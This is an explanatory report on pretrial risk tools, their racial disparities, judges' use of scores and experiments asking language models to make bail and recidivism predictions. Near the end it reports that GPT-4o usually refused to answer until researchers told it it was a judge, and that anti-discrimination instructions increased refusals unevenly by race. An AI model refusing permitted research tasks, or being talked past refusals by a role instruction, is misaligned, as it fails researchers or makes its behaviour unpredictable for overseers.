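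The data covered 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and 268 judges. The estimated risk of misconduct was 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. Adjusted for the court and time of the hearing, the release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. Differences in risk explained about a third of that gap. The remaining 4.2 points, or 62% of the gap, was a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference favored white defendants for 87% of judges.

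When the researchers also adjusted for criminal history and charge, as a conventional study would, the disparity fell from 4.2 points to 3.5. Some of the disparity operates through those two factors, so controlling for them hides that part.

Extending the line beyond the observed judges is the least certain step, but the researchers checked how wrong it would have to be for the gap to disappear. With white risk at 34.6%, Black risk would have to be 51.6%, a difference almost twice as large as they estimated. A bigger limitation is that the method counts recorded arrests as misconduct, so it leaves out discrimination by police.

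In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) applied the same method to two models built from the same cases. Neither model used race, and they set both to release 73% of defendants, as the judges had. A machine-learning model recommended release for white defendants at a rate 7.9 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The gap was 6.7 points for a simpler model inspired by the PSA, and 4.2 points for the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues had found that an algorithm for the same city could reduce racial disparities in jailing, but evidently leaving out race is not enough to achieve that.

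The published estimates imply that the machine-learning model would recommend release for about 65% of white defendants who would go on to commit misconduct, but only 49% of Black defendants who would. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the racial gap was statistically clear only when the model released fewer people than New York's judges did. So at the judges' actual release rate, most of the measured discrimination was extra leniency toward white defendants who would commit misconduct, and much less of it was needless detention of Black defendants.

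The missing outcomes had little effect on this measurement. The gap was only 1.2 points smaller when calculated from released defendants alone. That is encouraging for ordinary audits, though judges in another city might release different kinds of defendants.

### What each remedy costs

The most obvious remedy is to remove inputs that carry bias. This raises few constitutional problems because the tool still applies the same rule to everyone. But the New York models produced large racial gaps without using race, because other inputs are correlated with it. Removing criminal history would leave the PSA with little except age and the current charge. With less information, the tool also groups low-risk people with high-risk people, so some low-risk people go to jail.

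Another option is to set a different threshold for each racial group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues analyzed how this would affect public safety. Let *p* be a defendant's chance of committing a violent crime if released, and let *c* be the downside of detaining one person, as a fraction of the benefit of preventing one such crime. Detaining that person has a net benefit of *p* − *c*, so the best rule for safety is to detain everyone whose *p* is above *c*, regardless of race. If a court uses separate thresholds but jails the same number of people, it has to release some riskier people and detain some safer ones.

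They estimated the size of that loss for 3,377 Broward defendants, using their own model and detaining 30% of people under every rule.

| Fairness rule | Increase in violent crime by released people | Detained people who would go free under a single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

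A single threshold also had a drawback, because it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not arrested for a new violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The direction of these results follows from the mathematics, but the percentages are unreliable. The sample appears to share the follow-up error that Barenstein later found in ProPublica's file, which would make violence look more common than it was. The figures also use arrests to measure crime. If arrest records overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants', some of the people released under separate thresholds are less dangerous than they appear, and the thresholds harm public safety less than the figures suggest. This is less of a concern for violent crime, the outcome measured here, than it would be for drug offenses.

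Separate thresholds also face the greatest legal obstacle, because a court could release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect judges to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which few racial classifications survive. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), someone challenging a race-neutral tool under that clause has to prove a discriminatory purpose. Equal protection law thus makes it harder to correct a disparity with separate thresholds than to leave it in place. In Arnold and colleagues' simulation, race-specific release quotas for the most discriminatory judges cut the average disparity by 36%, but the quotas face the same legal obstacle because they classify defendants by race.

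A designer can instead adjust the scores. One method ranks each person only against others of the same race, so a Black defendant riskier than 90% of Black defendants gets the same score as a white defendant riskier than 90% of white defendants. A single cutoff then detains equal shares of both groups. In practice this has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each race, so it reduces safety by the same amount and probably raises the same legal problem.

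A newer method adjusts the inputs. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) traces algorithmic discrimination to inputs that differ between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. For example, if Black defendants who would come to every hearing have more past arrests on average than white defendants who would do the same, every model that counts arrests will rate them as riskier. The researchers used the random assignment of judges in New York to measure such differences, then removed them from the inputs before making predictions. This eliminated the measured discrimination and made the predictions more accurate, because the method also corrects for the missing outcomes of detained people.

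If that result holds elsewhere, fairness and accuracy conflict less than the Broward figures suggest. But it comes from past cases in one city with an unusually large number of judges, and a small county could not easily repeat it. Designers also need data on race to measure the differences. If the correction changes a defendant's score because of their race, it may face the same constitutional challenge as separate thresholds.

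The remaining remedy is to keep the scores and change the decision framework. San Francisco could have stopped unproven charges from triggering an automatic recommendation against release, and such rules are optional in newer versions of the PSA's guidance. Lum and colleagues suggest monitoring how often officers choose the more serious of two similar charges. They also suggest involving a defense advocate earlier, but admit that the police report is often not ready in time for the advocate to challenge a charge.

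A county can also raise the threshold for detention for everyone, or replace detention with supervision. Fewer people of any race then go to jail because of a false positive. However, more people miss court dates or are arrested, and the county has to pay for whatever replaces jail. These changes will not equalize error rates, but they don't classify anyone by race. They are the most practical place for most counties to start.

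### Who has to publish an audit

Section 1320.35 of California's Penal Code requires agencies to validate their pretrial tools regularly and aims to reduce bias by race, ethnicity and gender. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), it also requires disclosure of the tools' inputs, their weights, the scoring, accuracy by type of offense, and risk levels by ZIP code. The ZIP code figures matter because a tool that never uses race can still produce higher scores in Black neighborhoods.

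Some of this material is public, including Los Angeles County's validation report, *Validation of the PSA in LA County* (2021), and statewide data from California Courts (2024) on outcomes by PSA score and supervision level. But an agency can follow the usual validation method and still miss the problems that researchers found in San Francisco and New York, because that method tests scores only against the recorded arrests of released people. It does not require rerunning the recommendations without unproven charges or estimating what detained people would have done if released.

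Elsewhere, even basic checks are uncommon. HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* reports that jurisdictions rarely validate their tools on local data, which agrees with what pretrial agencies told the compilers of the national database. A defendant in such a jurisdiction may receive a score whose accuracy nobody has tested locally for any racial group.

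## What judges do with the scores

A risk tool can change who waits in jail only if it changes a judge's decision. In Kentucky, Wisconsin and Utah, researchers compared judges' decisions with and without a score or recommendation. In all three places, judges moved toward the advice when they had it but still rejected a large share of it.

### Kentucky's advice to release

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), the version that took effect in March 2011 had 12 questions worth up to 24 points, including 7 for a pending charge. Judges saw only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, yet judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

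In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature made the risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision and advised judges not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, though they could decline to follow this advice. Stevenson's 2018 study found that judges set money bail less often, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only slightly. The change then faded as judges returned to their old habits.

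The use of money bail can change more than the release rate because some defendants would have paid. If a judge drops money bail for 15 defendants and 12 of them would have paid it, only three more people go home. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median Kentucky judge overruled the release default about two-thirds of the time, nearly as often as judges had set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants before the law.

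Some judges had not looked at risk levels before 2011, so the law may have changed their decisions by giving them new information, advice, or both. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to isolate the effect of the advice. After the law, judges received a recommendation against money bail for defendants with 13 points but no recommendation for those with 14, although the two groups' records were about equally risky. The label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at 14 points, but it had done so before the law too. Albright therefore measured how much the gap in decisions at this cutoff grew after June 2011. For defendants just below the cutoff, the recommendation increased release without money bail by about 50%.

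A second test used people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label gave judges almost no new information. Release without money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. McKay points out that a judge's mistake is visible only after a lenient decision, when a released person misses court or commits a crime. A judge who followed the legislature's recommendation could share the blame with the legislature. The results fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if judges had felt obliged to do what the legislature asked.

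The advice also widened a racial gap, raising the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants with the same score similarly. Under the law, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If every judge had followed the recommendation, there would still have been a gap of 3.3 points, because a larger share of Black defendants had high scores.

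Most of the racial difference in response came from differences between judges in different places, not from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright's analysis let the response to the law vary by judge, the difference shrank by three-quarters. Fewer than 5% of defendants are Black in over half of Kentucky's counties, but more than 30% are in a handful. For every 10-point increase in the share of a judge's defendants who were Black, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker. Stevenson had also found no change in racial disparities after allowing for different trends in different courts. An auditor who checked Kentucky's scores and its recommendation would have found the same rule for everyone and missed the racial gap.

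### The Dane County trial

Researchers ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which makes it easier to separate the tool's effect from other changes. They had PSA scores and a recommendation for every case but gave them to the judge only in cases picked at random. At the first hearing, a judge there chooses mainly between a signature bond and cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes interim data from the trial on 1,891 first arrests.

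| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge and tool both for a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and tool both for cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool for cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool for a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

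Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with its recommendations by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. When the tool recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 52% of cases if they saw the PSA and 43% if they didn't. When it recommended a signature bond, they imposed cash bail in 11% of cases instead of 15%. These changes nearly offset each other, so the overall cash bail rate was almost the same with or without the PSA. A county that tracked only that rate would have missed the tool's effect.

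The researchers then asked whether the judges' decisions had become more accurate. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or was arrested. Randomization let them compare the number of errors in the two groups without knowing the total in either. The totals are unknown because of the selective labels problem: nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

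Suppose 200 defendants are randomly split into two groups of 100, and judges have the tool for only one group. They give signature bonds to 75 defendants in each group. Without the tool, 15 of the 75 miss court and 60 attend. With the tool, 12 miss court and 63 attend. Let *N* be the number of defendants in each group who would attend court if given a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but it should be about the same in both groups because the split was random.

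| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released and missed court | 15 | 12 |
| Given cash bail but would have attended | *N* − 60 | *N* − 63 |
| Total errors | *N* − 45 | *N* − 51 |

The tool prevents six errors whatever *N* is. The method also requires that defendants not know whether the judge saw a score. If a judge told someone "you scored as high risk", the remark might change that person's behavior, and *N* would then differ between the two groups.

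In the real trial, showing judges the PSA made no significant difference to how often they were wrong. But with fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the trial could easily have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points.

The tool acting alone is harder to assess, because no defendant in the trial had a case decided that way. Its errors would differ from the judge's only where the two disagreed. Among the 943 cases without the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and their outcomes are known. If 20% of them, or 39, missed court, cash bail would have been right for those 39 and wrong for the other 156, so following the tool would have added 117 errors. In another 89 cases, the judge imposed cash bail against the tool's advice, and it is unknown whether those defendants would have attended court on a signature bond. Following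 the tool in these cases would have avoided 89 errors if all of them had attended and added 89 if none had. Under the 20% assumption, the tool would therefore have made between 28 and 206 more errors than the judge.

The 20% is a made-up figure, and the researchers used more refined bounds, but they reached a similar conclusion. Always following the PSA's recommendations would have produced significantly more errors than the judges made, with or without the tool, for both missed court dates and new violent arrests. The extra errors were mostly false positives. The language model Llama 3's decisions on the same cases were also less accurate than the judges'.

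This comparison counts a needless cash bail and a missed court date as equally bad. In the invented example, the tool's stricter advice would catch 39 people who missed court but also lead to 156 needless cash bails. Following it would be worthwhile only to someone who thinks a missed date is at least four times as bad as a needless cash bail. The trial also measured what judges ordered, not time in jail. These can differ because some Dane County defendants pay their cash bail, and some with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

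### Utah, where the judges were harsher than the tool

The Utah trial, which Imai and colleagues analyzed in June 2026, covered 9,855 first arrests in four counties. Judges decided alone, using a file with the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal history the judge chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, the file also included the PSA.

Without the PSA, judges released only 18% of defendants on their own recognizance, while the tool recommended it for about two-thirds. In 53% of all cases, a judge imposed cash bail or detention on someone for whom the tool recommended release. The reverse happened in 5%. When judges saw the PSA, they released about 24% on their own recognizance, an increase of roughly five percentage points, which is far more than chance would explain in a trial of this size.

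The same risk tool left the use of cash bail unchanged in Dane County, Wisconsin, but increased release in Utah. Its recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions in Dane County and more lenient in Utah, partly because each place has its own decision framework. Dane County's judges also held hearings, while Utah's read written police accounts with nobody present to respond. The trials cannot separate the effects of these differences.

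Later arrests in Utah don't clearly show whether the judges or the tool were right. Among people who did not have the PSA in their file, 9.8% of those whom both the judge and the tool would release were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of those who got cash bail against the tool's advice. The judges may have spotted riskier people, or bail or jail may have made some of them more likely to be arrested later, as detention did in Philadelphia and Miami.

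### Whether bail would help

A risk score cannot show whether bail would help, so Imai and colleagues use the Utah data to propose a score that predicts what a person will do both if given bail and if released. They sort defendants into four types according to these two outcomes. The table shows two invented groups of 100 people.

| Type | Arrested if released? | Arrested if given bail? | Group A | Group B |
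|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 65 | 60 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 5 | 10 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 25 | 5 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 5 | 25 |

If two groups of 100 defendants were released, 30 people in each would be arrested, so a perfectly calibrated risk tool would give everyone in both groups a 30% risk. But bail would cut arrests to 10 in Group A and raise them to 35 in Group B. A **triage score** would estimate a defendant's chance of belonging to each type, and a court would combine those chances with how bad it considers each result.

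Suppose each arrest counts as a loss of 1 and bail as a loss of *c* per person, which covers the harm to the defendant and the expense to the public. Releasing everyone in either group produces a loss of 30. If a court ignores arrests that happen despite bail, as a risk score in effect does, the loss from bail is 100*c*, and the court should impose bail on both groups whenever *c* is below 0.3. If the court counts those arrests, the loss from bail is 100*c* + 10 in Group A and 100*c* + 35 in Group B. Bail is worth imposing in Group A only if *c* is below 0.2, and never in Group B.

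A court can also add a penalty for regret, for instance when it imposes bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Ordinary scoring treats this person the same as someone whom bail kept from being arrested, because neither is arrested after bail. The penalty makes bail for the first person count as a mistake.

Nobody can see which type a defendant belongs to, because each person gets only one decision. The researchers avoid this problem by calculating total losses from the arrest rate under each decision, which doesn't require knowing the number of people of each type. They still have to assume that people who got bail and people who did not were alike after accounting for everything in the file. This assumption is more believable in Utah than in most places, because the researchers had the same files as the judges, including the officers' statements. It would fail if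 a judge remembered something about a defendant from an earlier case that was not in the file.

Whether Utah's judges made better decisions with the PSA depended on the penalties the researchers assumed. The larger the penalty for cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better, because judges who had not seen the PSA imposed cash bail more often. A moderate penalty for regret also favored decisions made with the PSA, but this effect weakened as the penalty grew. For many combinations of penalties, the researchers could not tell from the data whether decisions were better with or without the PSA.

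The researchers also looked for the best simple rule under each set of assumed harms, and its results held up better than the judges' as the harm assigned to bail increased. The comparison favors the rule, because the researchers chose it to suit those assumptions, which the judges did not know. They have not built a triage score that a court could use, and to build one, officials would have to put a number on the harm of needless bail.

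### Which overrides beat the algorithm

An override may reflect useful information that the judge has and the tool lacks, or it may be a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tried to measure how often each happens in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool scores defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and on their risk of a new arrest, and recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest.

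Judges there overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Other researchers, including Anwar, Bushway and Engberg of the research organization RAND, have found frequent overrides.

A lenient judge will see more missed court dates than a strict one even if both predict equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers estimated how many of the 80 with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested, and compared that number with the total for the 80 the judge released. Some of the 80 low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated their behavior from the decisions of more lenient judges, relying on the near-random assignment of cases.

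On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. These shares are more reliable than the estimates for individual judges, most of whom had too few cases to measure precisely.

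The better judges were set apart by their use of information that the tool leaves out. The report judges received described the charges in detail, gave the defendant's address, and sometimes listed aggravating factors noted by a pretrial officer, such as a threat to a victim. The better judges did not override the tool more often, or for defendants who looked different on the factors it uses. Age, sex, race, party and experience did little to distinguish them from other judges, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

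The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the aggravating factors, which predicted a lot. They set money bail more often, while the better judges ordered drug treatment or mental health counseling more often. The weaker judges also overreacted after one of their cases involved a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, and the people they did release behaved no better.

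In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues present these differences as suggestive, and their findings cannot show that training weaker judges to consider the same factors as the better ones would help.

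The researchers assume that judges were trying only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, as the law there required. The results were similar when the researchers looked only at missed dates, only at new arrests or only at arrests for violent crimes, and within groups defined by race, age and charge. That makes it less likely that the judges were simply pursuing some other goal.

A difference in thresholds may explain why these findings seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the tool did worse than the judges. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked people. The Dane County researchers tested the tool's recommendations as they stood, which called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in 25%. A tool can rank defendants well and still give poor advice if the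 local framework sets the threshold too low. The two places also used different tools, so the threshold may not be the whole explanation.

### Do judges defer to the machine?

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city released more than half of the people the tool recommended detaining, so they were clearly not following its advice blindly. Critics of risk tools worry about automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

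Still, the advice influences judges. In the same city, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Defendants just above and just below that score differ very little, so the recommendation probably caused most of the drop. Kentucky's judges also responded to a recommendation about people they already knew were low risk.

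This kind of influence is automation bias only if it leads judges into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. In the Dane County trial, which is the best evidence on this point, judges' error rate did not change significantly, though it should have risen if they had copied the PSA's many false positives. The PSA may still have led judges to avoid some bad decisions and make others, leaving the average about the same, and the trial's results cannot show which defendants were affected.

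Judges' accounts suggest that they defer to risk scores selectively. The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed judges about the scores, and *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (techyes, 2024) describes the findings. Some judges valued the scores because hearings often last less than five minutes and a score gives them more to go on. They were also very aware of how their decisions would reflect on them. They often deferred to the score when a charge seemed to come from poverty or addiction and not to threaten public safety, because a mistake would do little damage to their reputation.

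What judges are willing to say about themselves in interviews may not match what they do, but these accounts agree with Albright's results, which come from court records. Both suggest that judges treat a score partly as protection from blame, and that it will have the least influence in frightening cases where an error would make the news.

### Why the effects are often small

One possible reason is that judges learn little from the scores. A judge who can read a defendant's record already has most of the PSA's inputs. In Dane County, judges agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing it, so it could change their decisions in only the other 30%.

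Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement with it by about six percentage points in both Utah and Dane County. In Utah, disagreement fell from about 58% of cases to about 52%. Utah's judges had nearly twice as many disagreements to reconsider, so the PSA should have had much more effect there if the number of disagreements were the main reason. The effect on release was larger in Utah mainly because the judge was harsher than the tool in almost all the disagreements there. In Dane County, the changes canceled each other out.

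Fear of blame explains more of the evidence. It accounts for judges who reject advice to release people they know to be low risk, and for the rise in releases when Kentucky's legislature took on some of the responsibility. It does not easily explain why judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected advice to detain at a much higher rate than advice to release. Those judges may have thought the tool was too strict, or trusted their own reading of the case more than the evidence justified.

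Habit and local culture probably matter too. Kentucky's judges gradually moved back toward their earlier practice even though the law stayed in force. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found that judges in Virginia varied widely in how they used a risk tool at sentencing and disagreed about whether they should use one at all. Sentencing has more goals than bail, but reformers had held up Virginia's tool as a national model.

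A county could get judges to follow its tool more often by making overrides harder, for example by requiring a written reason. In the mid-Atlantic city, that would probably reduce missed court dates and new arrests at the same release rate, but it would also overrule the few judges who do better than the algorithm. Elsewhere the result would depend on the local framework. If Dane County's judges had followed every recommendation, cash bail would have risen from about 25% of cases to 36%. If Utah's judges had done so, release on own recognizance would have risen from 18% to about 66%. A county therefore has to decide whether it wants the decisions its tool recommends before it pushes judges to follow them more closely.

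## Language models given the same facts as a risk tool

Court staff could give a language model the facts that the PSA uses and ask it how risky the defendant is. The PSA always turns those facts into a score the same way. A language model's estimate also depends on how someone words the question and interprets the answer.

### Ways to get a risk estimate

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each word that could come next, picking one and repeating. Suppose a clerk describes Daniel, the 22-year-old charged with theft, and asks whether he will miss court if released. The clerk can take the model's yes or no, but that answer doesn't show how close the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were, and it leaves the threshold for "yes" to the model.

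The clerk can also ask for a percentage. The model might write "35%", but it produces that figure the way it produces any other text, without necessarily calculating anything from past cases.

A programmer can instead read the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers before it picked one. If "yes" had 54% and "no" had 36%, with the rest spread over other words, the estimate is 54 / (54 + 36), or 60%. Some companies do not let users see these probabilities.

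The same model could therefore put Daniel's risk at 35% or 60%. One likely reason is how developers train models. They first train a base model to continue text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and give good answers, which is called instruction tuning. When a quiz question has one right answer, a good model should put nearly all the probability on it. Daniel's case has no single right answer, because some people with his record would miss court and others would not. A model that has learned to put nearly all the probability on one answer may still put 95% on "no" when a third of such people would miss court.

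In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) measured this problem on a task with known outcomes. They gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 people in a US Census survey and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. To calculate calibration error, they grouped people with similar scores and averaged the gap between each group's predicted and actual share of high earners. An error of 0.24 means the scores were off by 24 percentage points on average. The table gives some of their results for instruction-tuned models, alongside two statistical models trained on data from 1.5 million other people.

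| | Calibration error, answer word | Calibration error, stated number | AUC, answer word | AUC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | – | 0.79 | – |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | – |

The language models ranked people well, and most did so better than logistic regression, but the probabilities they assigned to the answer words were badly calibrated. Instruction tuning pushed those probabilities toward 0 and 1. The base version of Llama 3 70B was 7 points less confident than its accuracy justified, and the tuned version was 22 points more confident. Asking tuned models to state a probability as a number usually improved their calibration and made their ranking slightly worse.

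This does not make stated numbers safe to use. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites research showing that models' stated confidence is often too high. Cruz and colleagues also ran four other prediction tasks. At least one model was well calibrated on each task, but it was not always the same model. A court could not assume that the best model for predicting income would also be the best for predicting missed hearings. It would have to check the model against outcomes in its own cases, as it should with any risk tool.

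An audit would also have to check calibration by race. Two of the models scored Black people 17 and 13 points lower, on average, than Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. Most of the others had no gap that large.

When a language model describes a risk as "unlikely", a judge may picture a lower risk than the probability the model assigns to that word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities to such expressions than people do, and that using larger models does not reliably fix this. Having a risk tool calculate the number for the language model to describe would not necessarily help, because *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models also describe risks inaccurately when a statistical method supplies the estimate.

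### Llama 3 as a Dane County judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the most direct test on bail, using the cases in their Dane County trial. They had Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, choose between cash bail and release for each arrested person, but did not use its choices to decide any real case.

The prompt told the model that it was a judge in Dane County. It listed and explained 12 characteristics that feed into the PSA and gave the person's value for each. The model was to choose release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was too high, and cash bail if the risk of a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime was too high. It had to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail, then explain its decision. The model ran on a setting that always produces the same answer to the same prompt.

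The prompt's design may have affected the results. It didn't define "too high" or give local failure rates, so the model had to rely on its general training for both. In the trial's data, those rates were 18% for missed court, 25% for a new arrest and 5% for a new violent arrest. The model also had to answer before explaining, and because a model writes in order, the explanation could not have influenced the choice.

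Llama 3 imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge and made more errors overall. This was true for all three outcomes and in every racial and sex group the researchers checked. The difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant, so the extra bail brought no clear gain in safety or attendance.

As with the PSA alone, the researchers could only calculate a range for each difference between the model and the judge. To see why a range can be enough, suppose the judge released 300 people for whom the model chose cash bail, and 240 of them stayed out of trouble. The judge also imposed cash bail on 60 people whom the model would have released, and their behavior on release is unknown.

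| | If all 60 would have stayed out of trouble | If none of the 60 would have |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, model compared with judge | 180 more | 240 more |
| False negatives, model compared with judge | 60 fewer | No difference |
| Total errors, model compared with judge | 120 more | 240 more |

The model makes more false positives and more total errors no matter what the 60 people would have done. But the data cannot show whether the model would have prevented any missed court dates or arrests. The real findings have the same pattern.

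These results do not show that judges reason better than Llama 3 from the same facts. The judge held a hearing and could learn things that were not in the prompt. Llama 3's errors could also come from a strict threshold rather than poor ranking, as with the PSA's recommendations there. Asking Llama 3 for a risk estimate and comparing the model with the judge at the same release rate would have shown whether the threshold or the ranking caused the errors.

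The journal version, published in September 2025, presents the Llama 3 comparison as an illustration of the statistical method. The comparison covers one model and one prompt. Other researchers could repeat it cheaply with a newer model, because the method works for any system that can decide every case, and the trial data are public.

### Three models on the Broward cases

Mallari and colleagues used the 1,000 Broward County defendants whose descriptions Dressel and Farid had shown to lay people. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo, a smaller model with no built-in moderation. Each prompt gave the person's age, sex, charge, number of prior convictions and juvenile record. Some versions also gave the person's race. The researchers asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years, and ended each prompt with a half-finished sentence that led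 the model toward "yes" or "no".

All three models answered "yes" too often. In the data, 47.6% of defendants had a new arrest, and COMPAS and lay people predicted new arrests at close to that rate. The language models overpredicted for every racial group, most for Hispanic defendants, then white defendants, then Black defendants. Black defendants still received the most "yes" answers because more of them had a new arrest.

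The models' accuracy was close to that of COMPAS, with an average gap of less than two percentage points. With 1,000 defendants, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The best models came closest when the prompt included race, but adding race had no consistent effect. It made GPT-4o more accurate for white and Hispanic defendants but not for Black defendants, and it made Mistral NeMo less accurate for Hispanic defendants.

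Despite similar accuracy, the language models agreed with COMPAS in only 60% to 67% of cases. They gave the same answer as the majority of lay people in 83% to 87%, probably because the models and the lay people read the same short description, while COMPAS also used other information. If so, a county that replaced COMPAS with one of these models would get predictions close to those of people recruited online.

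The researchers then added COMPAS scores, lay people's predictions or both to the prompt. Each addition made the models more accurate and reduced the number of "yes" answers. For white and Hispanic defendants, the models became more accurate than the lay people. This only weakly supports replacing a risk tool with a language model, because the COMPAS scores helped the models most.

Adding a photograph also changed the predictions. The models answered "yes" less often, and their accuracy generally rose for white and Hispanic defendants, although the photographs came from a research database and showed other people. A placeholder picture with no visible race or gender had almost the same effect. Mallari and colleagues conclude that the models reacted to the presence of a picture more than to its content. But the prompts with pictures also included an instruction that the model was a judge,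 which the researchers added because GPT-4o otherwise usually refused to answer. The prompts without pictures lacked this instruction, so it may have caused some or all of the change.

Finally, the researchers told the models to ignore protected characteristics such as race and warned them that discrimination is illegal. For GPT-4o, this mostly helped or made no difference. Llama 3.2 answered "yes" so much less often that its accuracy fell in nearly every version of the test. Mistral NeMo became more accurate for white defendants and less accurate for Black defendants. The instruction also led to more refusals, particularly for Black and Hispanic defendants. A court would have to test such a warning on the exact model and prompt it planned to use, and again after changing either.

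### Could a newer model do much better?

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger ones are now available. No published study appears to have repeated either experiment with a leading 2026 model, so the error rates of Llama 3 and GPT-4o are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

Recent papers can also test older models. *AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) tested mostly small open models from 2024 and early 2025 on survey data about 1,412 young adults. The models predicted from 27 facts who would be rearrested within three years. In one version, a model played a prosecutor, a defense lawyer and a judge who debated each case over seven turns. The debate gave more stable results than a single prompt, but the models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy.

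The most accurate statistical model in that study was right 76% of the time, only slightly better than the 72% from predicting "no" for everyone. The highest AUC was 0.66. When the facts predict the outcome this weakly, a more capable model can gain little from them.

The same limit applies to a model that is given only the PSA's inputs. Suppose those inputs sort 300 defendants into three equal groups, in which 10%, 20% and 30% would miss court. The best possible model would give each group its exact rate. Its AUC would still be only 0.64, because no amount of reasoning could distinguish the ten people in the safest group who would miss court, or the 70 in the riskiest group who would attend, from others with identical records.

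Results from simple formulas suggest that existing tools are already near this limit. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes research on pretrial data from Florida and Kentucky in which models that fit on one page were as accurate as much more complicated ones. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses a formula with only age and the number of prior adult crimes for the same 1,000 Broward defendants, because earlier researchers had found that such short formulas do well on these data.

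A language model might add general knowledge about crime that a formula lacks. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested this idea on defendants from a study of sentencing. The model's predictions of rearrest explained nothing that the recorded facts didn't already explain. But this is a weak test, because the recorded facts hardly predicted rearrest either, and even criminal history did not help.

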